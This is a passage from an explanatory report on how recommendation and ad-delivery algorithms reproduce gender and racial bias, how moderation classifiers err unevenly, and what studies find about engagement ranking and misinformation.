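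The slant changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their views. The published version, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reaches the same conclusion from four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't rule out effects from long-term exposure or on especially susceptible people.

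These experiments count against the simple filter-bubble story, in which a one-sided feed soon makes people more extreme. They don't test the slower version, in which years of choices by the user and the system shape what someone finds interesting. Even a three-month experiment begins after most of that shaping has happened, and the effects of past ranking can persist in the list of accounts a person follows.

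Polarisation is also only one part of diversity of thought. A person could stay just as partisan while hearing about fewer subjects, meeting fewer arguments and knowing less about what other people are discussing. Researchers have measured the diversity of what people see and play, in some cases for millions of users, and they have measured political attitudes over periods from minutes to months. None of these studies measured changes in the range of ideas that people know about or take seriously.

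## How cost-efficient delivery and automated moderation reproduce social bias

A recommendation system can treat groups of people differently without being instructed to. Job adverts are the best-studied case. An employer can ask a platform to show an advert to all adults and find that most of the people who saw it were men. This can happen because some people cost more to reach than others, or because the platform has learned from past behaviour who tends to click on what. Moderation software can also disadvantage a group if the company running it looks only at average accuracy.

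### How an advert auction picks its audience

When someone opens Facebook and there is room for an advert, the platform's owner, Meta, holds an automatic auction among the adverts whose target audience includes that person. The advert with the highest total value wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

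total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Advertisers generally set a budget and let Meta choose the bids.

Suppose an advertiser bids 50 cents per click for a careers advert, without targeting men or women, and every user has a 2% chance of clicking. With a quality score worth 0.2 cents, the advert's total value is 50 × 0.02 + 0.2 = 1.2 cents. If the strongest rival for a man's attention is a video game advert worth 0.9 cents, he sees the careers advert. If the strongest rival for a woman's attention is a clothes shop's advert worth 1.5 cents, she sees that one instead, even though she is just as likely as the man to click on the careers advert.

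Advertisers tend to pay more to reach women than to reach men. *Online advertisement in a pink colored market* analysed Facebook's advert prices across 187 countries and reports a median premium of 30% for reaching women, though only 5% in less-developed countries.

An invented example illustrates how a 30% premium affects a neutral budget. 20,000 views by men are for sale at prices spread evenly from $5 to $15 per thousand, and 20,000 views by women at prices spread evenly from $6.50 to $19.50. To get the most views for the money, the platform buys every view below a price ceiling, which rises with the budget.

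| Budget | Price ceiling per thousand | Views by men | Views by women | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | $6.50 | 3,000 | 0 | 100% |
| $89 | $9.10 | 8,200 | 4,000 | 67% |
| $242 | $13.00 | 16,000 | 10,000 | 62% |
| $460 | $19.50 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 50% |

With $242, the advertiser could instead have bought about 12,800 views from each sex, or 25,600 in total. The efficient purchase gets 26,000, so the audience becomes 62% male for a gain of less than 2%. Few advertisers would notice that gain, and many would gladly give it up.

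### The science-careers advert

For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) ran a Facebook advert with the text "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) in 191 countries. They targeted men and women over 18 and offered up to 20 cents a click, later raising the limit in 29 mostly wealthy countries where the advert had reached too few people. Their figures add up to 2.53 million views by men and 1.98 million by women, or 28% more by men. Among people aged 35 to 44, the difference was 45%.

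Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that the advert was shown to women less often because other advertisers, especially retailers, had bid up the price of reaching them. Women clicked on the advert more often than men, on 0.167% of views compared with 0.131%, so maximising clicks wouldn't explain the gap. Women also made up most of Facebook's active users. To check whether the system had absorbed local prejudice, Lambrecht and Tucker compared countries, and found that women's education, employment and legal equality didn't predict the size of the gap.

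According to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, a click cost around 12 cents for either sex, with women more expensive by a tiny fraction of a cent. This small gap could understate the difference in market prices, because a system that skips the most expensive people makes the remaining prices look more alike. In the $242 example, women's views cost 30% more on the market but only 8% more among those the platform buys.

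Lambrecht and Tucker report that men also saw more of the advert on three other platforms. Marginal Revolution's *They modeled this* (2021) quotes Twitter figures from Scientific American that don't quite fit this pattern, with 66,000 views by women for about $46 and 52,000 by men for $31. Women accounted for more of the views even though each of theirs cost about 17% more.

The 191-country test was not randomised, and the role of price was inferred from separate data. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested that role directly by running identical Facebook adverts with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The share of men in the audience fell from over 55% at very low budgets to under 45% at high ones. Only the budget changed, so it must have caused the shift. A small charity and a large bank with different budgets could therefore place the same job advert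 and reach different people.

### What the platform has learned about who clicks

Price can't explain everything Ali and colleagues found. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of adverts, running each group at the same time with the same targeting. Bodybuilding adverts reached audiences that were over 80% male, and cosmetics adverts reached audiences that were over 90% female. Facebook doesn't report race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records to build audiences in which Black and white users lived in different regions, then inferred race from where Facebook delivered the adverts.

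Job adverts also reached skewed audiences. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber work, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi companies.

Viewers' reactions could have influenced who saw these adverts after the first few clicks. Ali and colleagues tested whether Facebook was also predicting those reactions in advance. They made stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98% transparent, so people saw a blank white square but the image data were still in the file. Delivery still differed significantly depending on the hidden picture. Viewers couldn't have reacted to a picture they couldn't see, so software must have classified the image and predicted who would be interested in the advert.

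Such predictions are based on past behaviour, which reflects who had which jobs and who saw which adverts. Meta's "Lookalike" and "Special Ad" tools found new people who resembled an advertiser's existing audience. An audit by Sapiezynski and colleagues, cited by Imana and colleagues, found demographic bias in both tools, even though an earlier legal settlement had required changes. If an employer's current applicants are mostly white, people who resemble them will tend to be white too, even if the software has no field for race.

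The same process affects creators. Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (*Break the Loop*, 2021) trained a common type of music recommender on listening records in which roughly a quarter of the artists were women. On average, the first song by a woman appeared in about seventh place in the recommendations. In a simulation where users kept listening to what the system recommended, moving male artists down a few places gradually raised women's share of the recommendations. Popularity bias probably explains some of the original gap, because a system that favours well-known artists will favour whichever group already has more of them.

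Recommenders built on language models learn from text as well as clicks, and can tailor suggestions to a user's stated identity even when they have no history for that user. Salinas, Shah and colleagues, in *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (2023), asked ChatGPT and LLaMA to recommend jobs for people of different genders and nationalities. Both models consistently suggested lower-paid jobs for Mexican workers and tended to suggest secretarial work to women. Newer models have since replaced both, so these results show that the problem can occur but don't measure how common it is now.

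### Whether the skew just reflects what people want

Women were more interested than men in the advert Lambrecht and Tucker studied, but saw it less. For that advert, the result counters a defence platforms can offer, which is that men and women differ in their interests and that showing lumber jobs mostly to people who would click on them serves everybody. *STEM and teens* (Cecere, Jean and colleagues, 2019) found something similar with 101 simultaneous campaigns aimed at high schools. Girls received 24 fewer views than boys on average, though girls aged 18 and 19 were more likely to click.

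The lumber advert is a harder case because men may well click on lumber jobs more often. The transparent images show that Facebook predicted interest before anybody had reacted, but not that the prediction was wrong.

A better test compares adverts for work that is as similar as possible. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann paired adverts for jobs that required the same qualifications, at companies with different proportions of male and female employees. Facebook tended to show the advert from the company with more male employees to a higher proportion of men. They found no such skew on LinkedIn, so advertising auctions don't inevitably produce it. Differences in users' qualifications or interest in the type of work can't easily explain the Facebook result, though their feelings about the two companies might.

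The same researchers' 2024 audit of education adverts used this approach for race. They ran adverts for public and for-profit universities at the same time, targeting the same audience, and the for-profit ones reached relatively more Black users. Black users may be more likely to click on adverts for for-profit colleges, but these colleges have aimed their marketing at Black communities for years, so the clicks may partly reflect earlier advertising.

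Even an accurate prediction about a group can be unfair to individuals. If 10% of men and 5% of women would like to hear about a job, a system with no better information than sex will show the advert to men first. Women who wanted to hear about the job lose out because of what other women prefer. Better predictions about individuals would reduce this problem, but the platform can collect the data it needs only by showing the advert to more women.

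### The US settlement with Meta

In June 2022, the US government sued Meta over housing adverts and settled the case. According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid the Fair Housing Act's maximum penalty of $115,054, stopped using Special Ad Audience for housing adverts, and built a Variance Reduction System. Meta chose to extend the system to employment and credit adverts.

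Meta's system compares the people who see an advert with those who were eligible to see it, weighted by how many adverts of any kind they had seen in the past 30 days. For each group, it takes the difference between the group's shares of the two audiences, ignoring the sign. The variance is half the sum of these differences. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and the delivered audience is 62% men, the variance is ½ × (0.12 + 0.12) = 12%. The system then raises or lowers bids to close the gap. It predicts which adjustment will help from a numerical summary of the user, without receiving the user's race or sex.

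Under the compliance targets, 91.7% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 views must have a variance by sex of no more than 10%, and 81.0% must meet the same limit for estimated race. The 62% male audience in the example would exceed the 10% limit.

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside with 36 pairs of identical adverts, spending $20 on each advert. They switched the system on for one advert in each pair by labelling it as housing. The adverts were for products such as golf and hair care, so leaving the other copy unlabelled broke no rules. In all 18 relevant tests, racial variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, falling below 5% in 15 of them. The researchers had to estimate the eligible audience from the adverts that used the system, which biases the comparison in its favour. The system still clearly has some effect, because adverts expected to attract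 very different audiences all ended up within ten percentage points of the same racial mix.

It also reduced the adverts' reach by an average of 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching each thousand people by 12.02%. In four out of six tests of an advert for a hair product expected to appeal to Black women, both of the groups compared saw less of the advert. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down, because it narrows a gap without making anyone better off.

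The targets have loopholes too. They count views rather than people, so showing an advert once to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. They also give every advert the same weight, whatever its size. Using data on political adverts, Imana and colleagues calculated that exempting the largest 19% of adverts would exempt 78.9% of all views. The agreement would allow this, but the researchers don't show that Meta did it.

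Meta's voluntary extension was weaker than the part the law required. Imana and colleagues ran the hair advert under different labels:

| Label on the advert | Black users' share of the audience |
|---|---|
| None (system off) | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

This test used one advert and three audiences, but it suggests that an employer who relies on the system gets much less correction than a landlord does.

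Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the $20 equally among four campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Advertisers generally can't split their budgets this way themselves. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for men and women, the platform rejected the advert because federal law bars employment adverts from targeting one sex. Meta could split the budget for them, since it already estimates race for the current system.

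Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that Meta's policy pages still had special rules for housing, employment and financial adverts in September 2026, but those rules govern what advertisers may do and don't show that the bid adjustments are still running.

### Rulings since 2025

Courts and regulators have begun to treat ad delivery as the platform's own conduct, separate from what an advertiser asks for. In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta, alleging that it steered for-profit colleges' adverts towards Black users and public universities' adverts towards white users. Meta claimed protection under Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what others post. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* of 24 July 2025 rejected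 this defence at that stage because the alleged harm came from Meta's steering, not from the content of the adverts.

The court hasn't found that Meta discriminated. At this stage, a judge has to assume that the claimant's factual allegations are true. The order describes the allegation as "archetypal" discrimination, but *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (Brody, 2025) presents this as the court's holding.

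On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Facebook had reinforced gender stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" mainly to women, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, according to Dotto's CNN report, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The campaign group Global Witness had paid to advertise real vacancies on Facebook with gender-neutral pictures and wording, according to Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026), a Turkish interview with a lawyer for the Dutch claimants.

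France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It said the system amounted to indirect discrimination based on sex and gave Meta three months to describe its remedies. Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

A German fraud case may also matter here. Rijo (2026), in *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad*, reports that judges in Frankfurt treated Meta's advert auction and feed ranking as control over content, so Meta lost the legal protection that hosting services normally have. The case did not involve bias, but its reasoning resembles the District of Columbia court's view of Section 230.

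### Moderation that works well on average

Platforms also decide what people see by removing posts or reducing their reach, and they use classifiers (models that sort posts into categories) for much of this. A classifier can have a low error rate overall but a high one for a small group.

Suppose 95% of posts are in a platform's main language, where the moderation classifier gets 3% wrong, and 5% are in another language, where it gets 20% wrong. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 20% = 3.85%. Engineers could cut the main language's error rate to 2%, which lowers the overall rate by 0.95 percentage points, or halve the other language's to 10%, which lowers it by only 0.5. If the two projects cost the same, a company that targets overall accuracy will choose the first, and the classifier will keep misjudging a fifth of the posts in the smaller language.

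The training labels can also be biased. Sap, Card and colleagues, in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), trained classifiers on widely used collections of tweets that people had labelled for offensiveness. The classifier trained on one collection flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. Labellers who were told about a tweet's dialect were less likely to call it offensive, so some of the bias came from labellers misreading ordinary usage. These figures predate today's language models, which may do better, but a newer model trained or tested on the same labels would inherit their mistakes.

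Moderation can differ between languages because of decisions about which tools to build. BSR, a consultancy that Meta hired to review its moderation during the May 2021 violence in Israel and Gaza, reported in 2022 that Meta had removed too much Arabic content relative to Hebrew. At the time, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Arabic speakers therefore faced more wrongful removals, while hostile posts in Hebrew were more likely to go undetected.

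Users' prejudices may also affect ranking. X lowers a post's score according to the predicted chance that a viewer will report it. If some viewers report posts in a dialect they dislike, the model can learn to predict those reports, and posts in that dialect will lose reach even if they break no rule. X's published weights make this possible, but measuring it would require data on who reports whom.

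### Why fairness criteria conflict

Companies can't remove all of this bias by programming the system to be fair, because reasonable definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose an advert could go to 10,000 men and 10,000 women, of whom 1,000 men and 500 women want the job. If the platform shows it to those 1,500 people, everyone who is interested gets an equal chance, but the audience is two-thirds male, a variance of 17% from the eligible group. To balance the audience, the platform must either leave out 500 interested men or pay to reach 500 women who don't want the job. The US settlement favours balance, which is easier to defend if women's lack of interest comes partly from never having seen such adverts.

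Moderation has a similar conflict. In a hypothetical example, a classifier checks 1,000 posts in language A, of which 100 break the rules, and 1,000 posts in language B, of which 200 do. In both languages, it catches 80% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other posts.

| | Violations flagged | Innocent posts flagged | Share of flagged posts that are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 80 | 45 | 36% |
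| Language B | 160 | 40 | 20% |

The error rates are equal, but a flagged post in language A is nearly twice as likely to be innocent. If the company raises the threshold for language A to correct this, it will miss more violations there. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a general version of this result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Their fairness conditions can all hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same underlying rate of the predicted outcome.

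## Whether engagement ranking spreads misinformation

Most posts reach people before any moderator or fact-checker has looked at them, so ranking strongly influences how far a false claim spreads in its first hours. Engagement ranking could do harm by showing false posts to more people, by leading people to believe more false things, or by encouraging publishers to produce more false posts. Each of these effects needs separate evidence, because a false story can reach millions of people who don't believe it, and a publisher can make money from a story that persuades nobody.

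Researchers can't check millions of individual claims, so they usually study posts that link to low-credibility sources, meaning publishers that fact-checkers or other raters judge to be often inaccurate. This is a rough measure of misinformation, because these publishers also run accurate stories and many false posts don't link to anything.

### How far false stories travel

In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Vosoughi, Roy and Aral reported that false stories travelled farther and faster on Twitter than true ones. Li, Bond and colleagues note in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (2026) that this pattern doesn't hold on every platform, though it is often quoted as a general law. The 2018 finding also wasn't about ranking. The data covered 2006 to 2017, and Twitter didn't rank its main timeline until 2016, so for most of that period users spread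 falsehoods with little influence from a ranking algorithm.

McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues offer an explanation in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024). They found that misinformation provokes more outrage than trustworthy news does, and that people will share outrageous stories without reading them first. A system that ranks stories by predicted shares would promote these whether or not they were true, adding to people's existing tendency to share them.

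Most people still see little content from untrustworthy sources, at least on the platforms where researchers have measured it best. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) uses data from all active US adults on the two platforms. According to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary by the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, the median user got 1.1% of their Facebook content and 0.1% of their Instagram content from untrustworthy sources. But about 23% of Facebook users received nearly 80% of this content. For the most exposed 2.5%, untrustworthy sources supplied roughly 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

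Rizoiu points out that a source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it twice, and those partners published only about 300 US fact-checks in January 2020. Covid vaccines are the only subject for which researchers have estimated how much misleading content fact-checkers miss. Unflagged misleading content about the vaccines had about 46 times the total impact of the content fact-checkers flagged. The 1.1% is therefore better read as a minimum.

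It is harder to say how much of this exposure is due to ranking. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, call it a common misperception that algorithms are largely responsible. The concentration of exposure among a minority fits their view, since people who follow unreliable pages will see a lot of them under any ranking. But researchers disagree about whether Facebook's algorithm filtered out untrustworthy news in 2020, as insideHPC's *Team Led by UMass Amherst Debunks Research Showing Facebook’s News-Feed Algorithm Curbs* reports. Li and Gao cite audits that found X amplified low-credibility content, including an observational one by Corsi (2024).

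### Likes in place of replies

Li and Gao think X's ranking score helps unreliable publishers because it is a weighted sum, so predicted likes and reposts can make up for a lack of replies. They treat likes and reposts, which take one tap and are often given without reading the post, as instant reactions, and replies and quote posts, which the user has to write, as thoughtful responses. They argue that low-credibility posts depend more on instant reactions.

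Real posts support this. When Li and Gao compared posts that had drawn the same total engagement, the mix was different:

| Average per post | Links to low-credibility source | Links to high-credibility source |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Likes | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Replies | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Replies as a share of replies, reposts and quotes | 33.0% | 46.4% |

Angry or disgusted wording was only slightly associated with a repost-heavy mix, much less than a low-credibility link was. If outrage explains the difference, it must come mostly from something other than openly angry language.

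Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranker and ran it in a simulation to find out what a different formula would do. They trained and calibrated it on 40.3 million posts about the US election, written by 4.3 million accounts between May and November 2024. By checking linked sites against lists of unreliable and mainstream publishers, they could label only 2.2% of the posts, 0.82% as low-credibility and 1.38% as high-credibility. Their neural network used 18 facts about each post and its author to predict four actions, whereas X's used thousands of facts to predict ten.

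In the simulation, each post gets views in proportion to its score, with about 101 views for a post with the median score. Artificial users then respond at the predicted rates. The average low-credibility post got 37% as much exposure as the average high-credibility post in the simulation, close to the 33% as many impressions it got in X's own counts.

Mainstream posts got about three times as many views as low-credibility ones, but this doesn't show that the ranking is harmless. Large news organisations have more followers, and might have led by even more in a chronological feed. Li and Gao didn't simulate a chronological feed, so their work can't show whether X's ranking amplifies low-credibility posts compared with one. It can show only how those posts would do under other ranking formulas.

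Li and Gao first tried changing the weights. Of the 2,083 sets they tried, 74.3% made low-credibility posts do better relative to mainstream ones. The set that worked best against low-credibility posts put all the weight on quote posts, which would give users a very different feed. The lower reply weight that X published in August 2026 made no detectable difference.

They then tried formulas that aren't simple sums. The most effective was a threshold rule, which multiplies the usual score by a gate:

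new score = usual score × 1 / (1 + e^(−(R − θ)/s))

R is the part of the score that comes from predicted replies and quotes, θ is the threshold, and s sets how sharply the gate rises from 0 to 1 as R passes θ. The gate is close to 0 when R is well below the threshold and close to 1 when R is well above it, in which case the post keeps its score.

Suppose θ is 1 and s is 0.25. One post gets 0.5 from replies and quotes and 1.2 from likes and reposts, for a total of 1.7. A second post gets 1.5 from replies and quotes and 0.1 from likes and reposts, for a total of 1.6. The usual formula ranks the first post higher. But the first post's gate is about 0.12, which reduces its score to 0.20. The second post's gate is about 0.88, which reduces its score only to 1.41.

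Li and Gao tested the rules on 2,500 low-credibility and 2,500 high-credibility posts, running each rule 100 times. The table shows how far low-credibility posts gained or lost ground:

| Change to the formula | Change in low-credibility views minus high-credibility views, per post |
|---|---|
| Halve the reply weight | +1.5 |
| Penalise a high ratio of instant reactions to thoughtful responses | −2.6 |
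| Let instant reactions only multiply thoughtful responses | −16.1 |
| Apply the threshold rule | −37.8 |

Low-credibility posts were already behind, and the rules with negative results put them further behind, though Li and Gao call these results a narrowing of the credibility gap. The direction of the results was the same in all 46 variations they tried.

### How much the threshold rule would help

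One of Li and Gao's results fits poorly with their explanation. If unreliable publishers do well because likes and reposts substitute for replies, then ignoring likes and reposts should solve most of the problem. But when Li and Gao set both weights to zero, they got only 6.9% of the threshold rule's effect. This makes sense because, in the predictions they report, replies and quotes already supply about 86% of a typical low-credibility post's score.

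The threshold rule probably works so well in the simulation partly because it makes exposure more unequal. Suppose the median post scores 4 and gets 101 views, while a strong post scores 8 and gets 202. If the rule halves the median post's score but doesn't change the strong post's, the scores become 2 and 8. The simulation still gives the median post 101 views, so the strong post, with four times the score, now gets 404. Mainstream posts tend to have higher scores, so their average lead in views grows even if the ranking stays the same.

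To help measure this, Li and Gao built a placebo version of the gate that required predicted likes and reposts instead of replies and quotes. It should have helped the posts that the real gate holds back, and they confirm that the two gates demoted opposite kinds of post. Yet the placebo's effect on the gap was only 12.1 views smaller than the real gate's. If the real gate's effect was the 37.8 views in the table, the placebo's was about 26 in the same direction, so only about a third of the benefit depends on replies in particular.

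The effect is smaller when total exposure is held fixed. The low-credibility share of exposure falls by 5.0% with a threshold of 1 and by 8.1% with a threshold of 2. These are relative changes, so a fall of 8.1% would turn a 20% share into about 18.4%.

Li and Gao also report that the rule does not reduce engagement on the platform, partly because the top 10% of posts stay the same. But X gathers about 1,500 candidate posts for each request, and few users scroll through the 150 that make up the top 10%. If each person's feed changed in the same way as the simulated ranking, most users would hardly notice, and the rule would do little to protect them. It could matter more for someone whose candidate posts all have middling scores, since most of the reordering happens among posts with those scores.

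The rule also doesn't assess whether a claim is true. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 posts, and found that the gate demoted misleading posts slightly less than the others. They also checked 851 posts with Community Notes, the corrections that X users write and rate, and these again depended less on instant reactions than similar posts without notes. They say the gate isn't a misinformation detector, and suggest combining it with a classifier that reads the text. Giving the classifier a low weight demoted misleading posts more and kept nearly all of the gate's effect on posts that rely on instant reactions. However, they had only those 400 posts to train and test the classifier on.

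A likely reason for the failure is that people argue with false claims. Writing a reply takes more effort than liking a post, but the reply may still be angry or thoughtless. X's former head of product has said that angry replies used to spread ragebait, and a threshold on predicted replies could protect those posts. Li and Gao's figures show only the immediate effect of changing the formula, because their simulated ranker never retrains on the new behaviour.

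### Whether people believe what they see

Li and colleagues (a separate team from Li and Gao) followed Americans through two periods when false claims were common, to see whether people became worse at telling true claims from false ones when they used social media more.

| | 2020 election | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September to November 2020 | December 2020 to June 2021 |
| Surveys | 5 | 7 |
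| Participants at the start | 1,400 | 1,200 |
| Participants with usable tracking data | 624 | 1,010 |

Before each survey, the researchers found news stories that had recently drawn a lot of engagement on social media and wrote statements summarising their central claims, some true and some false. Participants rated each statement from "definitely true" to "definitely false". The researchers turned the ratings into a sensitivity score, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Someone who believes everything or nothing scores 0.5, so the measure doesn't reward blanket scepticism. The average score was about 0.75.

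Li and colleagues found no significant decline in sensitivity with greater use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram, even among people who called a platform their most important source of news. The only significant associations were positive, with slightly higher sensitivity among people who reported more use of YouTube in both panels (coefficients of 0.011 and 0.008) and of Twitter in the Covid panel (0.008). These associations weren't significant in the tracking data, so they may come from people misremembering how much time they spent.

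This fits earlier research, which mostly found small or mixed effects. *Social media's contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections* (Garrett, 2019) found that social media use slightly increased false beliefs about Barack Obama in 2012 but had no effect on beliefs about the Republican candidate. For 2016, it found no overall effect on beliefs about campaign issues, although Facebook users differed from the rest. Nieman Lab's *Use of social media for news doesn't seem to increase false political* reports no significant correlation between getting news from social media and believing political misinformation in Mexico's 2021 elections.

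Experiments that take people off Facebook have had mixed results. Li and colleagues describe one from 2018 in which people who left for a month became less accurate about politics. In another, from 2020, those who left knew less about current events but were slightly less likely to believe three false claims. Facebook seems to have exposed people to both news and falsehoods, and the total time they spend on it doesn't show how much of each they see.

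Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues tested the effect of falsehoods more directly. For three months around the 2020 election, they removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. Exposure to these sources in the feed fell by about 70%, but there was no measurable change in any outcome, including belief in false claims and the ability to tell true from false. The same was true of the people who had been seeing the most posts from these sources, though the estimates for them are less precise.

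The change was small for most people, removing only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day. Everyone's feed also had less misinformation than usual, because Meta ran 63 emergency measures against falsehoods from around early November. By one estimate, these cut the share of untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that removing the remaining posts did little in the short run, but weaker evidence about what would happen if exposure rose well above its 2020 level.

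### An experiment in which ranking changed beliefs

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) reach a different conclusion in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, and they repeated it in the version published in 2026. They first had about 500 Americans vote up, vote down or pass on 72 short argumentative posts about six topics. Posts that were more toxic drew more votes. About 1,000 other people then gave their opinion on each topic, read a feed of three posts about it, and gave their opinion again.

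Burton and colleagues assigned each person at random to one of five ranking rules:

- Random ranking showed any three posts.
- Plain engagement ranking showed everyone the posts with the most votes, up or down.
- Personalised engagement ranking showed liberals the posts that liberals had voted up most, and did the same for conservatives.
- Bridging-based ranking showed posts with the most even balance of approval from the two sides.
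- "Intelligence-based" ranking showed people posts that the other side had approved and their own side had tended to pass over, in the hope of making beliefs more accurate.

Three of the topics were forecasts with a definite answer, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. To measure accuracy, Burton and colleagues drew 10,000 random groups of 100 people from each condition and compared how much their forecasts had improved. The table shows how often the groups with intelligence-based ranking did better, where 50% would mean no difference:

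| Intelligence-based ranking compared with | Accuracy of the group's average | Average accuracy of individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 67% | 80% |
| Personalised engagement | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging-based | 57% | 59% |
| Plain engagement | 17% | 25% |

Personalised engagement ranking left readers less accurately informed than any other ranking rule did. It also left them further apart on the three matters of opinion. They still rated their posts as the most insightful, so choosing a feed by user ratings alone would have produced the least accurate result.

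Readers shown plain engagement ranking found the posts less civil and more emotional than readers in any other condition did, yet surprisingly they did much better on accuracy than readers shown the intelligence algorithm, which was designed for accuracy. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* quotes Burton as saying that the intelligence algorithm improved accuracy compared with engagement-based ranking, but this is true only of personalised engagement ranking. In this experiment, showing people what their own side liked harmed accuracy, while showing them the posts that provoked the most votes did not.

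These effects look larger than they are. An average over 100 people varies much less than one person's answer, so a tiny shift is enough for one set of groups to win most comparisons. The 80% in the table corresponds roughly to a difference of 0.08 standard deviations between individuals. With about 200 people in each condition, a difference of that size on a single question could easily be chance, and drawing thousands of groups from the same people doesn't add information. There were also only three forecasts. A rule could do well because its top posts happened to support what later came true, and the results varied a lot from topic to topic.

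The panel studies and this experiment can both be right, because they varied different things. Li and colleagues compared how long people spent on real platforms, regardless of what the ranking had shown them. Burton and colleagues kept the time roughly constant and changed the ranking. They also controlled everything participants read about a question between their first and second answers, and asked for the second right after the reading. On Facebook, a false post competes with hundreds of others, and with television, friends and people's existing beliefs. Most people had also heard a lot about the 2020 election and Covid, while few have firm views on next month's stock prices.

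A feed therefore seems most likely to change beliefs when someone knows little about a subject and gets most of their information about it from that feed. These conditions may be common for local rumours or obscure health products, which these studies didn't cover. They may also apply to the small group whose political content comes mainly from untrustworthy sources, although Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found no sign of this.

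### What publishers learn from the ranking

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research on readers misses a second effect. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the information available to everyone gradually changes. Clementson calls engagement ranking a selection environment. A site that publishes ten stories a day will see which two did well and write more like them. A site that doesn't adapt may lose its audience and close, so the mix of stories can change even if no publisher changes its habits.

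Field experiments on readers can't detect whether ranking has made the supply of posts worse. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed posts from the feeds of about 8,000 people, too few for any publisher to notice among Facebook's 231 million adult US accounts. Both groups also drew on the same supply of posts, so if years of ranking had already made that supply worse, the comparison between them would still have shown no difference.

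There is good evidence that producers respond to ranking. YouTube creators made their videos longer or shorter when the company began ranking by watch time, and BuzzFeed's Jonah Peretti complained that Facebook's 2018 metric was rewarding the wrong kind of story. Psychologists have also found that people express more outrage after others reward them for it. But none of this shows that producers become less truthful, since they can change the length of a video, for example, without making it less accurate.

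The impressions data from X seem to count against the argument, but production costs could reverse the incentive they imply. If low-credibility posts get a third as many views as mainstream ones, a publisher who copied the most-viewed posts would copy mainstream news. But suppose a reported article costs $600 and its post gets 30,000 views, while an invented story costs $20 and its post gets 10,000. The reported article costs $20 per thousand views and the invented one costs $2. Language models have since made invented stories even cheaper to produce.

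Averages may also be a poor guide to what publishers learn. In Li and Gao's data, the top 10% of labelled posts received 98% of all impressions. When a few posts get nearly all the reward, publishers have reason to produce many cheap stories in the hope that one spreads widely. A newspaper that checks its facts can't publish as many. Ranking could also discourage reliable publishers, since *Algorithms alter political information flow on X feeds* (Price, 2026) reports that X's algorithmic feed makes news organisations less visible.

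The low exposure on Facebook in 2020 is better evidence against Clementson's view. The company had been ranking posts for years by then, yet untrustworthy sources supplied only about 1% of what the median user saw. But Facebook was also using fact-checks to hold such sources back, which gave publishers a reason to avoid getting caught. Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in April 2025, and according to UTS, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues think exposure "could increase considerably" as a result. Comparing what US publishers posted before and after that date would help test whether incentives affect what they post, although it would test the loss of a penalty more than the effect of engagement ranking.

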